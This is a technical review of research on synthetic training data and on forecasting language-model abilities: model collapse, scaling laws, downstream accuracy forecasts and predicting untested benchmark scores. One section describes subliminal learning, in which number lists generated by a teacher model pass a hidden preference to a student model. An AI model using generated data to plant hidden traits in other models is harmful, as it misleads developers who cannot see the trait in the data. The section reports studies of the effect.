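Rare material disappears partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one out of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new ones. The probability that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. A model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, so no later generation can recover it. A fact that appears in one out of 100,000 documents would almost certainly appear at least once in the million new ones.

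Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model-generated text with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some errors that the first model would never have produced. When every generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

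In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't normally throw away old data. They trained series of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new set of stories as large as the original. The loss on real stories rose with each round when the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, but it stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier data.

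The second case did better because it kept the original text, not because it had more data. When the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of the result for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. If each dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the first model's error. If all the data accumulate, round *i* contributes only 1/*i*² as much error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error never reaches 1.65 times the first model's, however many rounds there are.

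Mixing in real data prevents runaway decline, but synthetic data can still do harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which so much synthetic data accumulated that the final model was worse than one trained on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser et al.'s experiments with models that generate faces, adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in their language experiment, so those stories were probably more uniform than human writing. Adding new real data in every round also prevented collapse in earlier studies, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

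Rewriting should be safer than writing from scratch because every rewrite starts from a real document, so rare facts have a new chance to appear each time. This fits Kang's finding that textbooks showed signs of collapse after one round and rewrites didn't. But rewriters also make mistakes. Roberts and colleagues published examples of rewrites with wrong arithmetic, invented details and a contradiction of the source, though they didn't measure how common such errors are.

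A forecast of average loss might also miss damage to factual recall, because rare facts barely affect the average. None of these experiments measured recall of rare facts over repeated rounds.

### Traits that the text doesn't show

A developer can search synthetic text for wrong sums or missing facts, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that generated data can also pass on traits with no visible connection to its content. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and tests how robust the effect is.

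Cloud and colleagues tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on them without the instruction about cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than before. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

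Nief and colleagues found that it worked for more animals than this but depended heavily on the training method. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, with a setting called the rank determining how many. The effect was strong only at intermediate ranks, which differed by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

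The introduction before the question mattered just as much. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% at the best rank, but only if the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud"). Without that introduction, the figure was 12.9%. When the training introduction instead described the model as ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9% if the test used the same introduction and 0.9% if it used the Qwen one.

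These results make subliminal learning look less like a general hazard of synthetic data. The student models learned from about 10,000 short examples after their main training. Main training itself adjusts every parameter, and Nief and colleagues saw the effect vanish under that condition. However, Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover the OpenAI models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

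## Forecasting one ability before a model is trained

A developer planning a large training run may want to know how well the finished model will do on school math problems or a science exam. A scaling law gives only the model's loss, so most forecasters add a second step that converts loss into accuracy.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

In the first step, the forecaster trains a series of small models, often called a ladder, and fits a curve that gives loss from training compute. This is often the loss on the test's correct answers, since the loss on general text may have little to do with the test. In the second step, the forecaster fits a sigmoid that gives accuracy from loss:

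$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is how far accuracy can rise above that, *L₀* is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between *b* and its maximum, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve.

Take an invented test with four options per question, where *b* is 25%, *a* is 65%, *L₀* is 0.90 and *k* is 20. The table shows what happens if the model's actual loss turns out slightly higher than forecast:

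| Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 2% higher | Accuracy if the loss is 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 25.2% | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 0.90 | 57.5% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| 0.60 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.7% |

At either end of the curve, an error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy. In the middle, where the slope is *ak*/4, each 0.01 of loss changes accuracy by about 3 points, so a 5% error in loss shifts the forecast by 14 points. A forecast is also most useful in the middle, because a model goes from mostly failing to mostly passing there.

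The second step can fail even if the loss forecast is perfect. Suppose all the small models have losses above 1.20. They all score about 25%, and their scores would look the same if *L₀* were 0.70 instead of 0.90. But a large model with a loss of 0.80 would score 82% in one case and 33% in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues identified another problem with multiple-choice tests, which is that accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

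### Forecasts by developers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecast. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to results from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss on company code that was kept out of the training data. They used no results from GPT-4's own training, and the prediction was very close. They also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

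Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). The first step predicted the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, and the second converted that loss into accuracy using a sigmoid curve. Meta's small models alone didn't reach the upper part of the curve, so the fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had more training compute. Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer, so this assumes that a given loss on the answers means the same accuracy whatever the model trained on. Assuming the same of loss on general text would be a stronger claim.

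Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the accuracy of open OLMo models with a ladder that took about 1% of those models' compute. The forecasts were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points, which could easily hide the whole benefit of a new data mixture.

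More recent loss forecasts are very accurate. Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. It registered its forecast for the largest, a 25-billion-parameter model, before the result was known. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the run itself and was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's notes for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

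Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. Below about 10²¹ operations, accuracy on such tests stays near chance even as the probabilities models assign to correct answers steadily improve. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team therefore fitted the first step to those probabilities, and fitted the second step, the sigmoid, to models from other developers. All the Delphi models share one data recipe, so the first step holds the data constant. The second step relies on the other developers' models turning probabilities into correct answers in the same way as the Delphi models, although they were trained on different text.

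Some researchers skip the intermediate loss. Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute. For example, suppose a model scores 50%, so the logarithm of its accuracy is −0.69, and ten times the compute shrinks that logarithm to two-thirds of its size. Accuracy then rises to 63%, and another tenfold increase in compute raises it to 73%.

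Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and used the smaller runs to predict a run with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They report that this direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors compound. Its simplest form requires a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, but they also give a version that allows the ratio to vary. The method also requires small models that already score above chance, so it wouldn't have worked on the flat part of GPT-3's addition scores.

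Van Adrichem and colleagues designed their hinting method for that flat part, and they used the Delphi ladder to forecast GSM8K scores. They compared the method with a standard curve, whose forecast barely improved when they fitted it to larger models. Even when they included models trained with up to 10²² operations, the curve's forecast for the largest model was 12 points too low, because the models used for fitting still scored close to zero and so provided little information for the fit.

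Results were similar for released model families. On AIME problems, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The method still depends on averaging out random variation between training runs. Its best version had an average error of 3.3 points on GSM8K with several seeds at most budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. Van Adrichem and colleagues also note that Delphi is the only one of their five model families built as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe, so they can't separate the method's error in the other families from the effect of differences in how developers trained the models.

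### How often tasks follow a simple trend

Published forecasts may give too rosy a picture, since developers can choose which tasks to show. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead went back over all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. That study had proposed a simple relationship between loss and task scores:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

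Here *y* is the task score and *x* is the loss on a chosen body of text. If the formula is right, plotting the score against *e*^(*cx*) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to such a line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. As models got larger, scores fell in the first group, changed direction partway in the second, were very noisy in the third and showed no trend in the fourth. In the fifth, which they call breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply.

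The 39% figure is therefore the share of tasks that follow one simple curve in one study, and the other tasks may still be predictable by other methods. The breakthrough tasks follow a sigmoid, the shape that the two-step method assumes, although it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part. Tasks on which scores reliably fall with scale are also predictable in a sense.

The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the result, even though the models and their test scores stayed the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, the two kinds of model followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about passages of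 text, the models trained on RedPajama looked better with loss measured on C4 and worse with loss measured on code.

To see how much the experimental setup mattered, they then compared ten tasks that appeared in both the original study and a later one by Magnusson and colleagues. They measured the loss of all the models on C4. Three tasks looked quite different in the two studies:

| Task | Original study | Later study |
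|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | scores changed direction | clean trend |
| BoolQ | visible trend | no trend |
| MMLU | upward trend | upward trend, with a different shape and amount of noise |

The studies differed in model design, prompts and question format, and the original one gave fewer answer choices for CommonsenseQA. The BoolQ results differed because the models in the later study covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. Some tasks that seem irregular may thus be regular ones that researchers haven't measured well enough. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their claim to current practice and say that better techniques may overcome the problem.

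### Better tuning and its limits

The 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, in which Lourie and colleagues attributed the trouble with small models to poor tuning, is a step in that direction, but it deals with loss, not task scores. Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings at each size will therefore tend to underestimate the smallest models most, which distorts the curve.

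With thorough tuning, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters still held well at 268 million, but it may not hold at 268 billion. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because of *E*, the loss that remains with unlimited size and data. Small models' losses are far above *E*, so they provide little information about its value.

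Two invented laws show how badly this can go, where *n* is the model's size divided by 4 million parameters:

$$L = 1.00 + \frac{1.00}{n^{0.300}} \qquad\qquad L = 0.60 + \frac{1.40}{n^{0.193}}$$

Between 4 and 34 million parameters, the two loss predictions never differ by more than about 0.013, which a researcher could easily attribute to noise. At 4 billion parameters, the first predicts a loss of 1.13 and the second 0.97. If a steep sigmoid is then used to convert loss into accuracy, the two accuracy forecasts could differ greatly.

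Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that rescale the model's internal numbers. Pre-norm was better at every size they tested. When they fitted a separate *E* for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm on the fitted curves, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one *E*. They favored pre-norm, partly because they trusted the curves most near the data they were fitted to.

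So the two papers don't really conflict. Careful tuning improves the first step of the two-step method, at least over moderate distances, but does little for the second. The later paper avoids the second step by holding the training data fixed, so a lower loss should mean better abilities, even if nobody knows which ones. Lourie and colleagues say this doesn't work for research on data. A developer who wants to know whether adding synthetic math will help has "neither pretraining loss as a proxy nor reliable downstream scaling laws."

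### Forecasts from other developers' models

Training a ladder of models is expensive, and most ladders have only a few sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Its main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families, none of them trained to follow instructions, and uses their scores on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

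These scores largely rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasised math and code, and a third, for programming, brought this to about 97%.

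Within each family, the combinations rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the method also has two steps:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cdot S+\alpha)}}$$

*S* holds the model's three combined scores and *C* is its training compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* depend on the model family *f*, while *α* and *β* depend on the task but not the family. One family may need ten times as much compute as another to reach the same *S*, but two models with the same *S* should do equally well on the new task.

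Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They usually fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and tested it on the other 30. Many of the 47 already had near-perfect arithmetic scores, which made the test too easy, so for arithmetic they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs, since solving its word problems requires arithmetic.

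Although the curve was fitted to models that did poorly at arithmetic, it still predicted the stronger models' scores well. Predicting the scores directly from training compute worked much worse, at least partly because model families differ so much in how well they perform for the same compute. With dozens of models, the supposed jumps also looked like steep but smooth sigmoids. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

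This is good evidence that arithmetic in those models was predictable from their other abilities. It is weaker evidence about forecasting before training, because the test used the stronger models' actual scores on the standard tests. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to estimate those scores from smaller members of its family, and any error there would carry over. (Predicting one benchmark from others has further problems of its own.)

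The method assumes that different mixtures of training data move models within the same three dimensions. This allows for a lot of variety, and the 77 models included the Phi series, trained heavily on synthetic text, and several models trained mostly on code. But if a developer adds millions of generated arithmetic problems to the training data, the model may become excellent at subtraction while its scores on MMLU and HumanEval barely change. The curve would then predict a much lower subtraction score than the model gets.

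### What a compute budget can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also used other developers' models. They estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of compute, after the further training that usually follows the main run, rather than predicting the score of one model. They had results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others.

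For each test, they fitted a sigmoid meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at any given compute. They penalized a score above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it. This puts the curve near the top of the range without raising it to fit the few highest scores, some of which may be flukes.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. These are the estimated scores for a model with 10²⁴ operations of main training:

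| Test | Attainable score | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | stable |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | 42% | stable |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | some change |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest competition problems in the set) | 54% | kept rising |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. It doesn't mean that the models' scores were within 2 points of a forecast. Across all six tests, the average error in this share was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped, but less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't test whether an old curve extends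 to much larger models.

The method assumes that training data and techniques stay much as they are. If developers find better ones, more models than expected will land above the curve, and the forecaster has to fit it again. This happened in math, and synthetic problems and solutions may well be part of the reason, though Zhang and colleagues didn't separate their effect from that of other changes in training. Before any further training, models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5. A forecast of math ability based only on the main training run would therefore have missed much of what a model could do after further training.

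### Forecasts from the start of a training run

A forecaster can also wait until training has begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict the rest of a model's scores from the first 20% of its training run. NeuNeu doesn't assume a sigmoid or any other formula. It was trained on 144 runs (six model sizes, each trained on 24 datasets) scored on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 examples of how accuracy can change during training.

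Its inputs are the model's scores on the task so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. An average loss would discard most of the detail in these probabilities, and two models with the same average can differ a lot in which tokens they predict well.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on runs with new seeds, on C4 runs they had held back, and on quite different models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual sigmoid. They even gave the sigmoid the model's true future loss, so its error came entirely from the second step.

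However, the sigmoid had a handicap too, because it didn't use the early scores of the run it was predicting. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of their network that saw only those scores and no token probabilities. Its errors show how much the early scores matter:

| Task | Sigmoid with true loss | Network with early scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 points | 0.9 | 0.5 |
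| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 points | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 points | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 points | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On most of these tasks, the improvement comes mainly from the early scores, and the token probabilities add a little more. This makes sense because a model's early scores already reflect its data, design and seed. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow.

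Unlike a fixed formula, this approach doesn't require earlier models trained on the same data mixture, because the first fifth of the run shows how the new mixture is working. But that fifth has to be representative of the whole run. Many developers add more math, code and synthetic text near the end of training, and the early scores wouldn't reflect that change. A fifth of a very large run is also expensive, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

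*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) shows that a curve can fit early results well and still forecast poorly. It fitted curves to copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during the first 80,000 steps of one training run, then used the curves to predict HellaSwag accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. All the curves fitted the early data well (R² above 0.9), but the one based on ordinary loss missed the later accuracy by 9 points, while one based on how the model handled expert solutions to the task missed by 0.3 points.

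### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

If every available model scores at chance on a task, one option is to finetune those models on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that some models too weak to beat chance with a few examples in the prompt can do so after finetuning. With more training examples, even weaker models began to beat chance. They measured how this threshold moved with the number of training examples, then extrapolated to estimate where accuracy would start to rise with almost none.

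They described accuracy as flat until the loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, and rising in a straight line after that. The threshold depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\ 0\big)+B \qquad\qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

*B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope. The researchers fit the constants *k*, *α* and *C* to the fine-tuned models. To forecast an ordinary model's threshold, they set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt.

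They fitted this to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the strongest copies to see how early the forecast would still have worked:

| Test | Compute needed for the ability to appear, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
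|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A factor of four is useful, but Snell and colleagues note that it is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for abilities that smaller models already had. The GSM8K figure is also slightly too favorable, because one forecast that used more data than the earliest successful forecast narrowly failed.

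A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss can also allow a large error in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 models to forecast the loss at which the family would begin to solve APPS, a difficult set of programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 below that model's loss, and they estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss could change the forecast size by a factor of two or more. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

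The method predicts when an ability will begin to appear, but it is much less informative about how good the model will eventually be. It also requires training examples of the task, so it only works for abilities that someone has already thought of.

The method explicitly assumes that a threshold applies only to models trained on the same text. Snell and colleagues tested this with a second OpenLLaMA series that differed from the first only in its training data. With loss measured on C4 for both, MMLU scores began to rise at a higher loss in the second series, and the method predicted this from the 3-billion-parameter models alone. A developer could therefore use it to compare two data mixtures by training only small models on each. Snell and colleagues don't know whether the forecasts would hold for models trained by distillation, which may not have the same abilities as other models with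 equal loss. Much synthetic data comes from stronger models, so a developer who adds it only to the large model's training data would be relying on a threshold measured on models trained without it.

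## Predicting results on tasks a model has not been tested on

Forecasts from training compute are for models that don't exist yet. Ruan and colleagues found that scores on different tests largely rise and fall together, so once a model exists, its scores on some tests can help predict its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this kind of prediction.

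### Filling the gaps in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23% of the 11,172 possible scores. The scores come from developers, leaderboards and other testers, and the prompts and settings differ between sources.

Two numbers per model account for most of the differences in these scores. The first is roughly overall ability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and very long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher second number than the much newer GPT-5.5, so this number doesn't rank models by strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that links it to how much a model has trained on that kind of task, so targeted synthetic data would probably affect it.

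They report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance. If each model's scores are reconstructed from its values on those two factors, the squared errors add up to less than 10% of the scores' squared differences from the benchmark averages. However, they could calculate this only for small parts of the table with no missing scores. One part had 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors would explain a good deal of the variance even if the scores were random.

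A better test is to hide known scores and try to predict them. The method first converts each percentage score *s* to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then assumes that

$$\ln\frac{s}{100-s} \approx \text{overall level} + \text{model offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$$

The offsets reflect how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. Each model has its own *u* values and each benchmark has its own *v* values, and their products adjust for tasks at which the model is unusually good or bad. A program holds the *v* values fixed while it finds the best *u* values, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the formula matches the known scores as closely as it can. The formula is then used to predict the missing scores.

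For example, leaving out the rescaling, if the average model scores 50% on a benchmark (a log-odds of 0), a model with an offset of 1 should score 73%. If the products add up to −0.4 because the model is relatively weak at this kind of task, the prediction falls to 65%. On an easier benchmark with an average of 90%, an offset of 1 raises the prediction only to 96%.

### How accurate the predictions were

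| Known scores for the model being predicted | Median error |
|---|---|
| A random half of its scores | 4.6 points |
| Five benchmarks chosen to give the lowest error | 3.93 points |
| Five benchmarks chosen from a list of cheap ones | 4.55 points |
| Newly released model, one random score | 9.20 points |
| Newly released model, five random scores | 4.83 points |
| Newly released model, ten random scores | 2.57 points |

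By comparison, predicting each benchmark's average score for every model gives a median error of about 10 points. The five chosen benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard exam), Codeforces (programming contests) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles).

The 3.93 figure somewhat understates the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. Their test on newly released models is stricter in one way, because for each of the 27 models they used only data from models released earlier. But they counted the known scores as perfect predictions there too. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so with ten known, its median error is the smallest of the 11 errors on the unknown scores. The 2.57 figure is therefore much too low, and the 4.83 figure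 has the same problem to a smaller degree.

A median also gives little information about the worst errors. A range around the prediction had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. The method put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores differed by at least 5 points. Its predictions are accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests are worth running, but not to show whether a new data mixture raised a score by two points.

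The accuracy doesn't seem to depend on one particular table. On an updated version from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points when half of each model's scores were hidden.

### Which scores were hard to predict

Errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied widely, where few models had published scores, or where no other benchmark gave closely matching results. Most benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85 with their closest match. The lowest of these correlations was 0.62, for a set of safety tests. Some of the high correlations are due to chance, though. GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, which tests search agents, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both.

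Models with few published scores or no similar model in the table were harder to predict. Models trained to reason before answering were easier to predict than others, and stronger models were easier than weaker ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear link between predictability and parameter count among the 25 models whose sizes are public. That is too few models to rule out a link, but the result doesn't support the idea that larger models' scores on untested tasks are harder to predict.

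The method also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on, because it needs other models' scores to find the benchmark's offset and *v* values. The range that contained the true score 80% of the time was 32 points wide when only five other models had scores on a benchmark, and 23 points wide when 20 did.

A deeper problem is that the correlations partly reflect how developers train models. Most developers try to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge together, so scores on these rise together. Targeted synthetic data can break this pattern, as it did with WikiExpert, and a table of conventionally trained models would contain no similar case. Scores on a new kind of task may also depart from the pattern if nobody has tried to train models for it.

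### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates each question on 18 scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven scales cover mental skills such as logical reasoning and working with quantities, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet.

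Separating these demands helps explain why some questions are hard. For example, an exercise of ten simple additions that is marked right only if all ten answers are right has a higher volume than a single addition, but demands no more quantitative skill. A model could score lower on the exercise without being any worse at adding.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (an average correlation of 0.86). The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions.

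To measure a model's ability on one scale, they group the questions by their level on that scale and leave out any question with a higher level on another scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level and most of those at level 3. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile. Adding more hard questions to the set would lower the model's average score but should leave its profile about the same.

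Zhou and colleagues train a separate classifier for each model to predict the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The classifier's inputs are the question's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. They measure its performance with AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

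| Questions predicted | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in the classifier's training | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

On an unfamiliar benchmark, the classifier ranks such a pair correctly about three times out of four, which is useful but far from knowing whether the model will get a given question right. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones (0.79), and its accuracy fell much more on unfamiliar benchmarks.

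The work later appeared in Nature. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about it, gives "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, those models have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, so the 88% may well be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.5.

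The results also bear on whether scale makes models less predictable:

| Model | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Larger Llama models' results on individual questions were easier to predict. This may be partly because the set had few questions easy enough for the weakest models, as Zhou and colleagues note. It also had few questions hard enough for the strongest models, and o1 was somewhat less predictable than GPT-4o. Today's models are far more capable than o1, so the same questions would probably reveal much less about where they fail.

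### What demand ratings leave out

Unlike the table of scores, demand ratings don't require other models to have taken a test. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) point out that methods based on past results assume new models will fail on the same questions as old ones. They used 16 of the ADeLe scales to choose a small, varied sample of questions from a benchmark, tested a model on those, and estimated its full score. On Humanity's Last Exam, estimates from a 2% sample were off by an average of 2.9 points. This is easier than predicting results on an untested task, because the model answers some of the questions.

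Someone still needs the questions in order to rate them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, wanted to match AI systems to jobs, but most jobs have no dataset of real tasks, so they asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. People can use the resulting scores to choose where to try a system, but the scores don't show whether it meets the level a task requires. Prunty and colleagues also discuss a possible circularity in having one language model judge how demanding a question is for others, and argue that rubrics written by human experts reduce the problem.

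A model's success also depends on its tendencies, such as risk aversion and a willingness to answer when unsure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) got better predictions by combining these tendencies with abilities. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different results, which is consistent with the large differences in how often models guess on factual tests.

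The atypicality scale is meant to account for questions that may have appeared in a model's training data, but it can only reflect how common a question is in general. If a developer trains one model on thousands of generated variants of a rare problem, the problem's rating won't change.

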